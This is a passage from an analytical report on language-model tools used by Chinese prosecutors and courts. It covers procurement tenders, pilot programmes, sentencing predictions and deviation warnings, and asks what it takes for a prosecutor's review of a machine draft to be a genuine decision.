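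The system then drafts the review report, an internal document in which the prosecutor sets out the case and proposes what to do. The tender divides the report into five parts: basic information, the police's opinion, the evidence, the facts found and the prosecutor's opinion. For the police's opinion, the system takes the facts and legal provisions from the police's recommendation to prosecute and replaces phrases such as "our bureau" to suit the procuratorate's point of view.

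Because the system generates text for all five parts, the draft can include a machine recommendation. If the draft recommended prosecuting the courier for theft, that recommendation would depend on every earlier stage. A prosecutor who disagreed would have to work back through the evidence to find out whether the model had weighed it badly or misread a page.

To propose a sentence, the system combines a calculation based on sentencing rules with "AI sentencing", a method the tender does not explain. Suppose the courier admits the theft, the benchmark is ten months, and the reductions, which are invented here, are 20% for the plea and 10% for the owner's forgiveness. The calculation gives 10 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 7 months. If the model misses the owner's forgiveness, the same formula gives eight months. The arithmetic is correct both times, so the prosecutor would find the error only by checking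 the facts used in the calculation.

The system also searches past judgments for similar cases, once the prosecutor has confirmed which facts it should match. After the court has ruled, the system compares the police's opinion, the indictment and the judgment and shows where they differ. If the indictment valued the bicycle at 2,800 yuan and the judgment at 3,200, the prosecutor could look into the difference and, if necessary, challenge the judgment.

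This comparison would show the office how the court's decision differed from the indictment. Because it leaves out the system's draft, it would not show how often prosecutors had changed the system's proposals or whether those changes were right.

Prosecutors elsewhere already use language models to look for errors by courts. *龙江检察 "数字"到"数智"的跨越式进阶* (蔡 and 翟, 2026) describes a county procuratorate in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang that uses one to help analyse criminal judgments. Its 770 review rules cover 368 offences.

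### Checks on the police

The agent for police procedure has 22 checks. One looks for suspects whom the police did not take to a detention centre within 24 hours of detaining them. Others look for suspects held too long after arrest, searches with incomplete records, and expert findings that the police did not pass on to the suspect or the victim. Two concern whether the police recorded a suspect's admission of guilt in their requests to the procuratorate.

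These checks could protect suspects and give the procuratorate more findings to act on when it supervises the police. In 2025 procuratorates nationwide called for corrections to unlawful investigative acts 87,000 times, according to the SPP's work report. Tired people are also bad at checking thousands of forms for a missing signature or an impossible date.

Most of the 22 checks concern documents. A model can compare the time of detention with the time of arrival at the detention centre, but it cannot verify that an officer recorded either time correctly. No check tests directly for a coerced confession, and the closest is a search for interrogation records so similar that someone may have copied them. Identically worded answers from three suspects, for example, would give a prosecutor good reason to question whether the suspects actually gave them.

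The tender also appears to contain a copying error. About 30 entries for drug cases and forensic evidence have descriptions that belong to checks on police procedure. The entry for showing publicity videos, for example, describes a check on whether at least two people made copies of physical evidence. The procuratorate and the company will have to settle what these entries should do, so the tender is weaker evidence for these functions than for the eight agents.

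### The targets in the tender

Shanghai's tender requires the agents to answer with at least 90% accuracy and to complete at least 95% of their process tasks. The finished system must support at least 500 cases and generate at least 1,000 documents a month, and at least 20 offices must use it. The company must also process more than 20 million pages of past case files.

Meeting the accuracy target would still leave a reviewer much to correct. Suppose a draft report contains 20 answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. On average two answers would be wrong, and the chance that all 20 were right would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real errors tend to cluster, since one badly scanned page can spoil several answers. The target also does not define what counts as an answer, and it treats all errors alike, so a wrong postcode could count the same as a missed alibi.

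The company must build the test set for evaluating the models. Outside testers must examine the software, its security and its encryption before the procuratorate accepts the system. The tender does not require outside testers to check whether the legal conclusions are right.

The targets for use are modest. To meet the minimum, each of the 20 offices would handle 25 cases a month with the system and produce about two documents per case. Shanghai could meet the targets even if prosecutors used the system only for drafting and ignored its analysis of the evidence.

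### Systems already in use

Shandong's procuratorates have been using a comparable system since early 2025. It covers seven common offences, including dangerous driving, intentional injury and theft, and has eight functions, such as reading files and reviewing evidence. By April 2026 prosecutors had used it in more than 27,000 criminal cases, according to 王 and 李. The system uses Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen) and other language models.

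Users had called its functions more than a million times, or about 37 times per case. That suggests regular use but is little evidence of how closely anyone read the results. Opening a document might count as one call, and generating a report as several.

Liu Mengya, a prosecutor in Jinan, the provincial capital, told reporters that a case with several suspects could fill a hundred volumes or more and take weeks to read. The system now analyses a case's basic information, procedural history, main facts, proposed findings and contradictions, and writes the reading notes. Liu said prosecutors then think carefully and carry out their own examination before determining the facts.

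A prosecutor who writes reading notes by hand has to read the file first, but one who uses the system's notes can have a complete set without opening most of the volumes. Liu's account is consistent with an examination that includes reading the file and with one that does not, and the number of cases does not show which is more common.

The procuratorate of Jinghai district in Tianjin set up its own model in February 2025. Global Times' *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model, which runs on a local server and which the office trained further on case data. In dangerous-driving cases, the system compares the new case with earlier ones and proposes a range for the sentence and the fine.

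This offence is a sensible place to start. Most cases involve drunk driving, and blood-alcohol level is a number. The law limits the punishment to one to six months' detention and a fine, which also limits the harm from a bad proposal. France's experiments also use traffic cases, but Jinghai's model proposes a punishment directly.

A sentencing range is relevant only if the driver should go to court. In 2025 procuratorates received dangerous-driving cases against 255,000 people and prosecuted 230,400, according to the SPP's work report. Some of the remaining cases may have been pending, but prosecutors clearly did not charge everyone. When a driver moved a car a few metres in a car park, deciding whether to prosecute may be harder than deciding how long the sentence should be.

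Li Zonghui, an academic who studies AI and law, told Global Times that courts and prosecutors should be careful not to rely too heavily on a technology that makes errors, especially in criminal cases. The article includes no error rate for Jinghai's model. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the office may have replaced this one.

The procuratorate of Xihu district in Hangzhou, eastern China, combines a calculation based on sentencing rules with a search for similar cases. Prosecutor Cong Xinsha said at a government press event that the office had used this method in 16,000 cases by October 2026 (周, 2026, *用数智技术赋能检察监督、守护民生*). Both parts of the method could work without a language model. The office also uses agents to search electronic data in intellectual property cases for accomplices the police missed.

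### Eight hundred pages in ten minutes

In August 2026, a prosecutor in Shihezi, Xinjiang, received a request to approve an arrest, with a file of seven volumes and more than 800 pages. 潘 and 孙 (2026), in *“云石智检”跑出办案“加速度”*, report that the prosecutor uploaded the file to the office's own system and received a draft report of more than 20,000 characters in just over ten minutes. Reading a file of that size had previously taken at least several days, and prosecutors generally have seven days to decide on an arrest when the suspect is already in detention.

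The Shihezi system processes the whole file at once instead of retrieving fragments, which avoids the problem in the bar fight example, where parts were summarised separately. But a model can also miss a detail in text it has processed in full, and 20,000 characters can hold only part of what 800 pages contain.

The draft quotes questions and answers from interrogations word for word, with page numbers. Where evidence conflicts, the system must set the original passages side by side. These are better safeguards than a summary, which could lose the difference between "the owner lent it to me" and "the owner never minded", two statements that could have different legal consequences. The article presents the quotations as a way to deal with suspects who later withdraw a confession. They could equally help a suspect show that an earlier statement did not amount to a confession.

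The system also scores the suspect's "social danger" on 59 items and puts the result in a spreadsheet. Yuncheng's older program relied on an official to enter the information, but the Shihezi system makes the assessment as it reviews the file. If it extracts the facts for the score itself, a factual error could raise the score and also appear in the report. A prosecutor might then mistake the score and the report for independent evidence.

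Every output carries a compulsory label stating that it is for reference only and must be verified before use. The office has made verification the prosecutor's job, but the ten minutes of machine time don't make it much faster. Prosecutors can use the page numbers to check the draft's quotations, but they still have to read the file to find what the draft omitted.

潘 and 孙 also report that the office developed everything itself, from the code to the model. The office probably adapted a model that anyone can download and wrote the surrounding software, since a city procuratorate is unlikely to have trained a capable language model from scratch. The system runs on a network with no outside connection, which protects confidential files but makes it harder for outsiders to test.

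### The national pilot

The Supreme People's Procuratorate began a national pilot in April 2025. The first group was ten provincial-level procuratorates: Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Anhui, Shandong, Hubei, Guangdong, Sichuan and Guangxi. According to its *Pilot program for building smart procuratorates launched* (2025), the programme concentrates on 18 types of crime and case with large numbers of files. The offences it names include eleven of the twelve groups in Shanghai's tender.

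Local offices were already experimenting when the SPP set out its plan. Shandong had started building its platform before the pilot, and Jinghai, in a city outside the first group, had set up its model two months earlier. The Shanghai tender describes the plan as "1+N", where "1" is the SPP and "N" is the provinces that meet its conditions and build their own applications within a shared national framework. This explains why the systems have similar functions but can use different models.

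In March 2026 the work report of the Supreme People's Procuratorate (SPP) still described assistance with the whole criminal process as a pilot. That month the SPP held a national conference in Hubei on software that fills in case records automatically. The SPP's *SPP advances intelligent prosecution for high-quality case handling* (2026) reports that the conference called for more computing power, standardised electronic files and better knowledge databases. Standardised files matter because one police station may send a form as clean text while another sends the same form as a crooked photograph.

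By November 2026 the pilot had grown to 18 provincial-level procuratorates. 杜 (2026), in *由“数字检察”向“数智检察”迈进*, lists eight functions:

- filling in case records
- reviewing cases
- assisting with sentences
- finding similar cases
- drafting documents
- comparing the police's opinion, the indictment and the judgment
- supervising the opening and conduct of police investigations
- preparing prosecutors for court

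More than 700 procuratorates across the country were using systems for common offences such as dangerous driving, theft and fraud, and had handled more than 70,000 cases with them, an average of about 100 per office. China prosecuted 1.4 million people in 2025 alone, so the systems probably reached only a small minority of prosecutions, even though a case can involve several people. If the national case count includes Shandong's platform, that province's total from April would make up more than a third of it.

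Pilot offices told the newspaper that drafting review reports, indictments and other documents took about a third less time. Shihezi's saving was much larger, from several days to ten minutes, but the ten minutes is the time the program took to produce a draft. The saving of a third may also account for the time prosecutors spent correcting drafts. If so, it is a better guide to ordinary work. Neither figure shows whether the finished documents had fewer errors.

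蔡 and 翟 reported in August 2026 that prosecutors in Heilongjiang had used a language model system in 4,249 first-instance prosecutions that year, or 43.35% of the cases it could handle. That implies about 9,800 suitable cases, more than half of which went ahead without it. A function for reviewing arrests, introduced on 1 May, had assisted with another 627 cases. The article does not explain why prosecutors did not use the system more often, although officials at the provincial meeting it covers acknowledged uneven development between areas and a lack of understanding in some of them. Some prosecutors may have found it quicker to read a simple drunk-driving file themselves than to check the system's draft.

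## Language models in the courts that receive the prosecution's recommendations

After a prosecutor approves a machine recommendation, the judge is the next person who can catch a mistake in it. Chinese judges rarely reject a prosecution. According to *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the annual report of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), courts acquitted 294 people in 2025 and let procuratorates withdraw the prosecution of another 1,235. Procuratorates prosecuted 1.4 million people that year. Any correction a judge makes is therefore more likely to concern the sentence or a detail of the facts than guilt, although in plea-leniency cases the court should generally adopt the sentence that the procuratorate proposes.

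### When judge and prosecutor consult the same program

A judge's review of a prosecutor's recommendation works best when the two make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses one in five factual errors. If they miss errors independently, 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. But if the judge consults the same language model that misled the prosecutor, its output may confirm the error. In the worst case, the judge misses every error the prosecutor missed, and 20% get past both. Any other source of error they share can have the same effect.

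Chinese courts and procuratorates share tools. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the 206 system, now in its fourth version, suggests sentences to both judges and prosecutors. So does Xiao Baogong, a program that predicts sentences from earlier judgments. A district procuratorate in Guangdong has used another program, Little Judge Bao, since 2022, and various courts use it too. Judges and prosecutors can ignore Xiao Baogong's suggestions, but a judge who consults it may only be repeating the prosecutor's search.

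Separate programs can have the same problem if they learn from the same judgments. When a court adopts a prosecutor's proposed sentence, the database records it as the court's own. A program trained on such judgments learns partly from prosecutors' proposals, so a judge who uses it to test a new proposal is partly comparing that proposal with earlier ones.

### The Faxin model

On 15 November 2024 the SPC presented Faxin, a national language model for legal work. Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024) names the People's Court Press as the developer and describes the model as infrastructure for the legal profession, with uses such as speeding up court paperwork. According to China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024), the platform is also meant to give the public easier access to legal services and had gathered 320 million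 pieces of legal data by its launch.

In *AI for China's Courts*, Sprick traces the training data to four databases run by the SPC. The largest holds almost 160 million judgments, which record what courts did, including their mistakes. Another is a library of edited cases that the SPC chose as examples to follow. It holds just over 5,300 cases, according to the SPC's annual report. The other two are a collection of laws, cases and academic writing, and an internal website where court staff ask and answer legal questions.

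A laboratory at Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest developed the model. It builds on Modelbest's MiniCPM, which according to Sprick is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Shandong's procuratorates also use Qwen. Further training can make two models built on the same base quite different, but they may still misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way.

Marketing material for Faxin promises a "correct political orientation". This probably makes little difference in routine cases such as bicycle theft. Sprick expects judges to find the model's guidance especially attractive in politically sensitive cases, because it lets them feel they share responsibility for a difficult decision.

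It is unclear how the SPC tested Faxin. Sprick instead uses LawBench, a Chinese test of legal language models that has no published result for Faxin. The models tested predicted sentences remarkably well but were much worse at citing or applying specific articles of law. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap. Even so, a judge who tried such a model on a few closed theft cases might find the predicted sentences convincing and wrongly conclude that the legal reasoning was equally good.

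Most courts had some kind of AI before Faxin. According to an official 2023 report cited by Sprick, 98% of courts used generative AI and 91% used sentencing tools. The 98% figure seems too high for language models in today's sense, and may include programs that fill in templates. It also counts courts, so a court could count as a user if one judge tried a tool once. In March 2026, the SPC said that it was developing AI for trials cautiously, in an "auxiliary" role, and that only judges can bear responsibility for decisions.

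### Trial assistance in Shenzhen and Hainan

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched version 1.0 of its AI-assisted trial system in 2024. According to the Blavatnik School, the system runs on the Supreme People's Court's model, with further development by the Shenzhen court. Building on a national model saves a court from collecting the legal data itself, and a correction to the model can reach every court that uses it. An error can also reach all of them, so a judge who asks a colleague in another city for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer.

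Hainan's High People's Court uses AI to extract the key facts of a case and help write the judgment, drawing on earlier rulings. The Blavatnik School reports that judgments take over 50% less time to produce, written judgments 70% less, and procedural documents up to 90% less time to draft. It does not say who measured these savings or give a date. The figures probably come from the court itself.

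If the 70% is time saved on writing and the 50% is time saved on the whole process of reaching a judgment, faster writing could account for the full 50% only if writing used to take at least 71% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Otherwise judges must also be spending less time on something else, such as reading the file. That might be harmless if the system reliably finds the relevant pages, but the figures don't measure whether it does.

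### A judgment drafted from the prosecution's papers

Shanghai's courts have ordered a much larger system as part of their "digital court". The tender for its case-handling functions, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, gives the winning bidder twelve months from signing the contract to complete the work, so this system may not be finished either.

The system has to draft judgments for nine common offences, including theft, fraud, dangerous driving and intentional injury. It extracts the facts from documents such as the indictment, the sentencing recommendation, the defendant's signed plea statement and the record of the hearing. It uses these to write sections on the facts, the evidence, the defence lawyer's arguments and the court's reasoning, then checks the draft for logic and correct use of the law.

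Two of those four documents come from the prosecution, and a third, the plea statement, comes from a procedure the prosecution runs. Suppose the courier pleaded guilty and the indictment does not mention the claim that the owner had lent the bicycle. The draft judgment will probably omit the claim too, unless someone raises it at the hearing. The judge could still find it in the police file, but nothing in the draft would give the judge a reason to look there.

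The judge can also change the circumstances that affect the sentence and have the system rewrite the court's reasoning to match. This saves typing if the judge has already thought through the change, but otherwise the system supplies reasons that nobody used to reach the decision.

How closely the system analyses a case depends partly on the plea. If the defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment, the agent that compares the two sides' arguments concentrates on the prosecution's account of the facts, the law and the sentence. Otherwise, it looks for points of dispute and for changes in the defendant's position. This sensibly saves effort in most cases, but a case with a false confession would also get the less thorough analysis. The agent that analyses the facts is supposed to examine a case more deeply whenever the evidence conflicts. In the Gansu killings, where the suspect had confessed,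 it would have had to detect the two unexplained bloodstains to trigger that deeper examination.

The tender also contains a more independent check. For ten types of criminal case, an agent selects from 85 review points and compares the police file, the indictment and the hearing record for contradictions and gaps. Because it reads the police file directly, it could find the courier's claim even if the prosecutor's system missed it.

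The same tender describes two ways of suggesting a sentence. In the first, one function must produce a range for drunk driving that is linked to the prosecution's recommendation. For assaulting a police officer and obstructing official duties, the function includes the prosecution's range in its data. In the second, the sentencing agent calculates a sentence from the facts and the sentencing guidelines, then compares it with the prosecution's recommendation. The second method is more useful as a check. If the prosecution proposes five months' detention for a drunk driver and the agent calculates three from the guidelines, the judge can ask about the difference. If the calculation includes the prosecution's range, the two numbers may agree only because of that.

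Faxin, which the Shanghai system uses to search for similar cases, scores earlier cases for similarity and sends the judge only those that score 70 or higher. A ruling that acquitted someone who had borrowed a bicycle might score 65 against a file that looks like an ordinary theft. The judge can also search in their own words, but to find the ruling that way, they would have to suspect that such a ruling existed.

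### When the program reviews the judge

A deviation warning is an alert that a human's decision differs from the system's prediction for similar cases. The program checks the judge's decision, which reverses the usual roles. Jiangsu's High People's Court has a platform that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the judge's sentence deviates from it. If the deviation ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning.

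The Blavatnik School does not give the formula, but an obvious one is the difference between the judge's sentence and the predicted sentence, divided by the predicted sentence. In the courier's case, the earlier calculation came to seven months, or eight if the model missed the owner's forgiveness. Suppose the judge decides on five months and the threshold is 30%. If the model correctly predicts seven months, the ratio is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%, and the judge gets no warning. If it predicts eight, the ratio is 3 ÷ 8, or 38%, and the judge gets a warning because the model misread the file.

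If the judge had imposed the mistaken eight months, the ratio would have been zero. A deviation warning can therefore flag a judge's unusual mistake, but not one the judge adopts from the program. Such a ratio is also much stricter for short sentences, because a difference of two months is 29% of a seven-month sentence but only 3% of a five-year one.

Shanghai's case-handling tender includes eleven alerts meant to make criminal sentencing more consistent, for example in fines for fraud, suspended sentences for intentional injury and sentences for dangerous driving. Twelve others flag likely slips, such as a missing fine or a failure to deduct time already spent in custody. The two groups call for different responses. Forgetting to deduct 40 days in custody is a mistake whatever other judges do, but a judge may have good reasons for an unusual sentence, such as one suspended because the victim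 had started the fight.

A second tender, *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, is for a supervision subsystem due for completion by 31 December 2026. Some of the subsystem's alerts would directly protect defendants, including one for judgments that omit the defence lawyer's arguments and another for those that omit the right to appeal. The tender's stated aims include finding procedural errors and risks of corruption before a case ends.

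The system displays low-risk alerts quietly and forces higher-risk ones on the judge's attention. If low-risk alerts go unanswered for a long time, it can temporarily force those too. Judges mark each alert as helpful or unhelpful and can add a more specific response, such as "checked and corrected". The system reports the results by court and publishes an honour list of the best courts, departments and types of alert. The tender sets no penalty for marking an alert as unhelpful. But a court that has developed an alert looks better when judges mark it as helpful, so the percentage of helpful ratings may overstate how often the alerts were right.

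### Whether judges must explain a departure

There is little evidence of a national rule requiring Chinese judges to explain in writing why they reject the AI's advice, although press reports have repeated this claim since 2022. In Chen's *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, the director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre says that the "smart court" system connects to every working judge's desk. Chen also reports the court's claim that AI has a role in every verdict. Neither statement means that judges must justify disagreeing with the AI.

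Other evidence suggests that judges do not have to explain every departure from an AI recommendation. The SPC's 2022 Opinions on judicial AI let users opt out of it. The Blavatnik School describes sentencing tools whose suggestions judges are free to disregard, and does not mention written reasons. Shanghai's supervision tender calls for judges to respond to alerts but does not require a reasoned explanation for every departure. The requirement is best treated as unconfirmed. An individual court could still have such a rule, and a judge whose supervisor asks about a warning will have to explain the decision anyway.

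### Consistency and the cost of departing

The best argument for deviation warnings is that people who did the same thing should not get very different sentences because they had different judges. A warning can help a defendant facing an unusually harsh sentence as well as prevent an unusually lenient one. It also arrives before the judgment takes effect, when the sentence is easier to correct than on appeal.

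Corruption is another reason. According to the SPC's annual report, the authorities punished 995 local court staff and nine SPC staff in 2025 for abusing their powers over trials or enforcement. If a bribed judge suspends a sentence in a case where almost every other judge would have imposed prison, a program can detect the difference without waiting for a complaint. It will be less effective against a judge who knows the threshold and stays just below it, or who falsely records that the defendant surrendered voluntarily, which lowers the predicted sentence.

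The SPC says its new national platform issues warnings during a case, whereas supervision used to happen afterwards. Regions that had tried the platform for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the national average. This is weak evidence that the warnings reduce appeals, because the platform also changed how courts file and manage cases, and those regions may already have had lower appeal rates.

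The main objection is that warnings discourage every departure, including justified ones. A judge might think five months is slightly better than seven for the courier, but choosing five may lead to a warning, a conversation with a supervisor and a note on the file. A judge who chooses seven to avoid this saves perhaps half an hour and keeps the courier in prison for two more months, even though no rule forbids the shorter sentence.

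This drawback is greatest when the prosecutor's proposal came from a similar prediction. A judge who wants to impose a lower sentence then faces both the rule that favours adopting the proposal and a warning that the lower sentence is unusual. The warning may look like separate support for the proposal, even though both came from the same past judgments. If judges adopt the proposed sentences as a result, those sentences become training data for the next version of the model, which will then seem more accurate.

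A court could reduce these problems by having a second judge review a random sample of the cases that triggered no warning. No other part of the process would be likely to find sentences that were wrong because the judge had followed the prediction. The review would also show whether the judges who received warnings were making more mistakes than the others.

### Judges who used ChatGPT

Courts elsewhere have had to rule on judges' use of public chatbots. In October 2025 an appeals court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had used ChatGPT to write part of the judgment. The judge had left in a line from the chatbot offering a revised section ready to copy and paste. The appeals court ordered a new trial before a different judge.

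The appeal worked as a check here, but only because the judge carelessly left that line in the judgment. If the judge had deleted it, the appeals court could have examined the reasons in the judgment without learning that a chatbot had written some of them. The judge's signature did not show that the judge had read the text closely.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, by contrast, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process when a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from therapy fees and included the answers in the ruling. It reached this conclusion because the judge had made a reasoned decision before consulting the chatbot.

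Shanghai's sentencing agent is supposed to start automatically once the trial has opened, so a judge may see the sentence it calculates before forming a view. The court could instead have the judge enter a provisional sentence before seeing the calculation. The judge could still change the sentence afterwards, and the record would show whether the calculation had led to the change.

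## When a reviewed recommendation is still the prosecutor's own decision

Colombia's Constitutional Court could accept a judge's use of ChatGPT because the judge had already reached a reasoned decision. Prosecutors who work with the Chinese case-review systems often see the machine's draft first, so their offices need a different defence. It usually runs like this:

1. The law gives the decision to a prosecutor.
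2. The tool only offers advice, which the prosecutor can reject.
3. A prosecutor reviews the output and signs the document.
4. Therefore the decision remains the prosecutor's.

A reviewed recommendation can be the prosecutor's own decision in two senses. In the first, the prosecutor is answerable for it, so a court treats it as the prosecutor's act and expects the prosecutor to defend it. This follows from the law and the signature, almost regardless of what the prosecutor did before signing. In the second, stronger sense, the prosecutor made up their own mind, which depends on how they reviewed the output. A suspect needs the decision to be the prosecutor's in this stronger sense, because holding someone answerable does little to protect the suspect from a charge that nobody thought about.

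### The power to decide and the freedom to disagree

Prosecutors hold the legal power to decide nearly everywhere. In England, the Prosecution of Offences Act 1985 gives every Crown Prosecutor the same powers to start and conduct cases as the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, though they must use them under the Director's direction. China's 2018 organic law on procuratorates makes prosecutors responsible for decisions within their powers and leaves major ones to the chief prosecutor. But these laws establish only who may decide, so a prosecutor would hold the same power even if they decided by tossing a coin.

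It can be hard to tell whether a tool only offers advice. Guo and Yang distinguish systems that suggest options to an official from systems that produce the decision and ask the official to confirm it. They put Shanghai's sentencing references in the first group. A system in the Suzhou courts belongs to the second, because it extracts the facts of simple cases and generates a judgment that the judge only has to confirm. Guo and Yang think this is faster but partly undermines the judge's autonomy.

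A judge can reject either system's output, but doing so takes more work in Suzhou, where a judge accepts the draft by confirming it and may have to write a new judgment to reject it. Shanghai's procuratorate has ordered review reports that are closer to the Suzhou model, since the software drafts every part, including the prosecutor's opinion.

An office's management practices can further discourage prosecutors from disagreeing with a draft. Jiangsu's assistance system also tracks the number and quality of each prosecutor's cases and generates performance results that count towards promotions and rewards. Guo and Yang do not report that rejecting a draft lowers anyone's score, but a prosecutor who rewrites many drafts will probably finish fewer cases.

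胡 (2025), writing in the *Procuratorate Daily* about Zhejiang's pilot, wants the use of AI models to become standard procedure for handling cases. Prosecutors would still be free to disagree with the output, but a compulsory first draft would mean they could no longer choose to read the file before seeing the machine's version. The Shandong prosecutor whom 王 and 李 interviewed already describes the human examination as building on the generated reading notes.

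Even a prosecutor who feels free to reject the recommendation depends on earlier choices about the software. Pizarro Zúñiga warns that discretion can move to the people who select the data, set the parameters or write the code. In Shanghai, someone chose to train the system to extract far more kinds of detail from dangerous-driving files than from files on illegal business operations. That choice will affect every draft in both kinds of case, though the prosecutor deciding a case does not make it.

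### Three things that offices call review

Most of the argument depends on what "reviews" means, and offices use the word for at least three activities. Sign-off is a human's formal approval of an output, with or without checking it first. Verification means checking the output against the evidence or law cited in support of it. Independent judgement means that the prosecutor weighs the evidence and the law, and would have decided differently if these had supported a different decision, even if the machine's recommendation had been the same.

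Suppose a system recommends charging the courier with theft. Its draft gives the bicycle's value as 2,800 yuan, cites the camera recording, and states that the courier admitted taking the bicycle without permission, with a link to page 31. But on that page, the courier says the owner had lent it the week before.

Prosecutor Ma reads the draft, finds it sensible and signs it after three minutes. This is sign-off without verification or independent judgement.

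Prosecutor Tang follows every link, corrects the sentence about the interview and signs. Tang has verified the draft but left its recommendation unchanged, even though the correction removed the supposed admission.

Prosecutor Song makes the same correction and sees that the case now depends on the loan. Song asks the police for the messages between the courier and the owner, and reads them before deciding whether to charge.

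If the messages contradict the courier, all three prosecutors may bring the same charge in the same words. Nobody could tell from the three indictments that only Song had considered whether the courier was telling the truth.

Thinking hard does not replace verification either. A prosecutor could carefully weigh the draft's version of the interview without ever opening page 31, and so make a genuine judgement about a confession that the courier never made.

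How much review a decision needs depends on what is left to decide after the prosecutor has verified the facts. In a French speeding case, a prosecutor who has verified the speed, the limit and the driver's identity has little left to weigh. In the courier's case, the prosecutor still has to answer the difficult question after verifying the facts.

### Whether a charge needs someone who can defend it

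In their essay for The New Atlantis, Andrews and McCants argue that a criminal charge needs a person who can justify it. When the prosecutor in the New Mexico shooting signed the charge of aggravated assault, she took on the work of defending it against motions, proving it to a jury and explaining it on appeal. If she was wrong, others could examine her reasoning and correct it.

In their view, a language model cannot meet this standard, however accurate it becomes, because it leaves no audit trail and has no authority of its own. Better models may make the problem worse, since a more professional memorandum is easier to mistake for a reasoned decision.

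This is a strong objection to what Ma did. If the defence asks why the charge is theft, Ma can give only the reasons in the draft, one of which is false. The objection is much weaker against Song, who can defend the charge without mentioning the software. A prosecutor who tests a colleague's suggestion against the file and adopts it for their own reasons has still made the decision.

A trained lawyer can defend almost any arguable charge after the fact. In the New Mexico case, a prosecutor who received a draft for attempted murder could have stressed that someone fired near a deputy's car. If the draft had been for aggravated assault, the same prosecutor could have stressed the lack of proof of intent. Either explanation would sound reasoned in court. Prosecutors must be able to defend a charge for the decision to be their own, but that ability does not prove that they chose it. Asking what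 evidence would have changed the decision, and whether the prosecutor looked for it, would be a better test.

Andrews and McCants propose four constraints on AI in prosecution. The office should define the legal terms and approve the rules for applying them. The same facts should always produce the same output. Prosecutors should be able to reconstruct how the system produced that output, and the office should revise the rules when cases expose a fault.

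Requiring the same output every time seems the least useful of these. It would make errors easier to reproduce and study, but a program that always recommends attempted murder is no more correct than one that does so half the time. Two experienced prosecutors might also disagree about the New Mexico file. Being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a recommendation is more important. The prosecutor in that case also left her reasoning out of the charging documents, but her office could ask her to explain it, an option it would lose if the recommendation came from a program.

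The essay also proposes using AI differently, to compare charging decisions with the office's approved policy and flag departures, which prosecutors would then have to explain. Like the deviation warnings in Chinese courts, this could discourage justified departures. However, a prosecutor could challenge a written policy more easily than a prediction based on thousands of past sentences.

Andrews and McCants also worry about how people become competent reviewers. Junior prosecutors learn by drafting, making mistakes and having a supervisor correct them. If a model writes the drafts, the juniors may never acquire the judgement the office will later rely on. The essay includes no measurements of this effect. A good supervisor could use faulty machine drafts as exercises, but this would take time, and the office probably bought the software to save time.

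### Police summaries, juniors and templates

Prosecutors have long read police summaries, signed documents that juniors drafted and copied paragraphs from templates. Few people would say that a decision isn't the prosecutor's own because its wording came from a template. The question is why a language model's draft should be different.

The comparison is right that prosecutors have to rely on work they have not fully checked. A senior prosecutor who signs forty drafts a week cannot read forty files in full, and no justice system could work if every signature required it. The comparison also shows that some objections to AI apply just as much to older practices. If three minutes is too little time to review a machine's draft about the courier, it is also too little to review a police officer's summary that contains the same mistake.

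A supervisor can ask a junior prosecutor why a draft recommends a theft charge. The answer may be incomplete or self-serving, but the junior has read the file and may remember that something in it seemed odd. A model asked the same question only generates more text. A police officer who wrote a misleading summary may have to explain it in court, which a model cannot do. Supervisors also learn which colleagues are careless, but what they learn about a model may no longer hold after an update.

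The number of cases affected matters too. A careless junior may spoil a few dozen files before anyone notices, while a fault in a model used across a province can affect thousands at once. Templates also reach thousands of cases, but a lawyer can approve a template's wording once, whereas a model generates a new draft each time.

A language model is easier to check than a person in one respect. An office can run it on 500 closed files and compare its recommendations with what the evidence supports. It can also rerun a file with one fact changed, such as the suspect's nationality or the owner's forgiveness, to see whether the recommendation changes. This second test would not work properly with a junior prosecutor, who would remember the file. An office that has run such tests may know more about the model than about some of its staff. An office that has not run them has less reason to trust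 the model than to trust a junior whose work it has corrected for two years.

### What the rules demand of the reviewer

China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, although the ordinary rules of criminal procedure and data protection apply. The most specific national text is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under it, AI may not decide a case in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, users may refuse AI help or stop using it, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it.

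These principles protect the judge's power to decide and freedom to disagree, but they do not define what counts as review because they do not specify what a judge must read or check before adopting an output. The Opinions also encourage courts to develop the deviation warnings that can discourage disagreement. The Opinions are a policy for courts and do not bind procuratorates.

The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the main points to the national legislature in March 2026. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) also reports that Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer, thinks judges should go through the details of a case themselves instead of relying on AI summaries. Li wants detailed guidelines on how courts may use AI, which the Opinions do not provide.

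The procuratorates' formula that people lead and machines assist is even less specific. 费 and 吴 (2025), academics at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, interpret it strictly in an opinion article for the *Procuratorate Daily*. They call it an iron rule that an AI conclusion can take legal effect only after a prosecutor has reviewed it independently, rationally and substantively. Ma's signature certainly would not meet this standard, and Tang's corrections probably would not either. The article is not binding, although the SPP's own newspaper published it.

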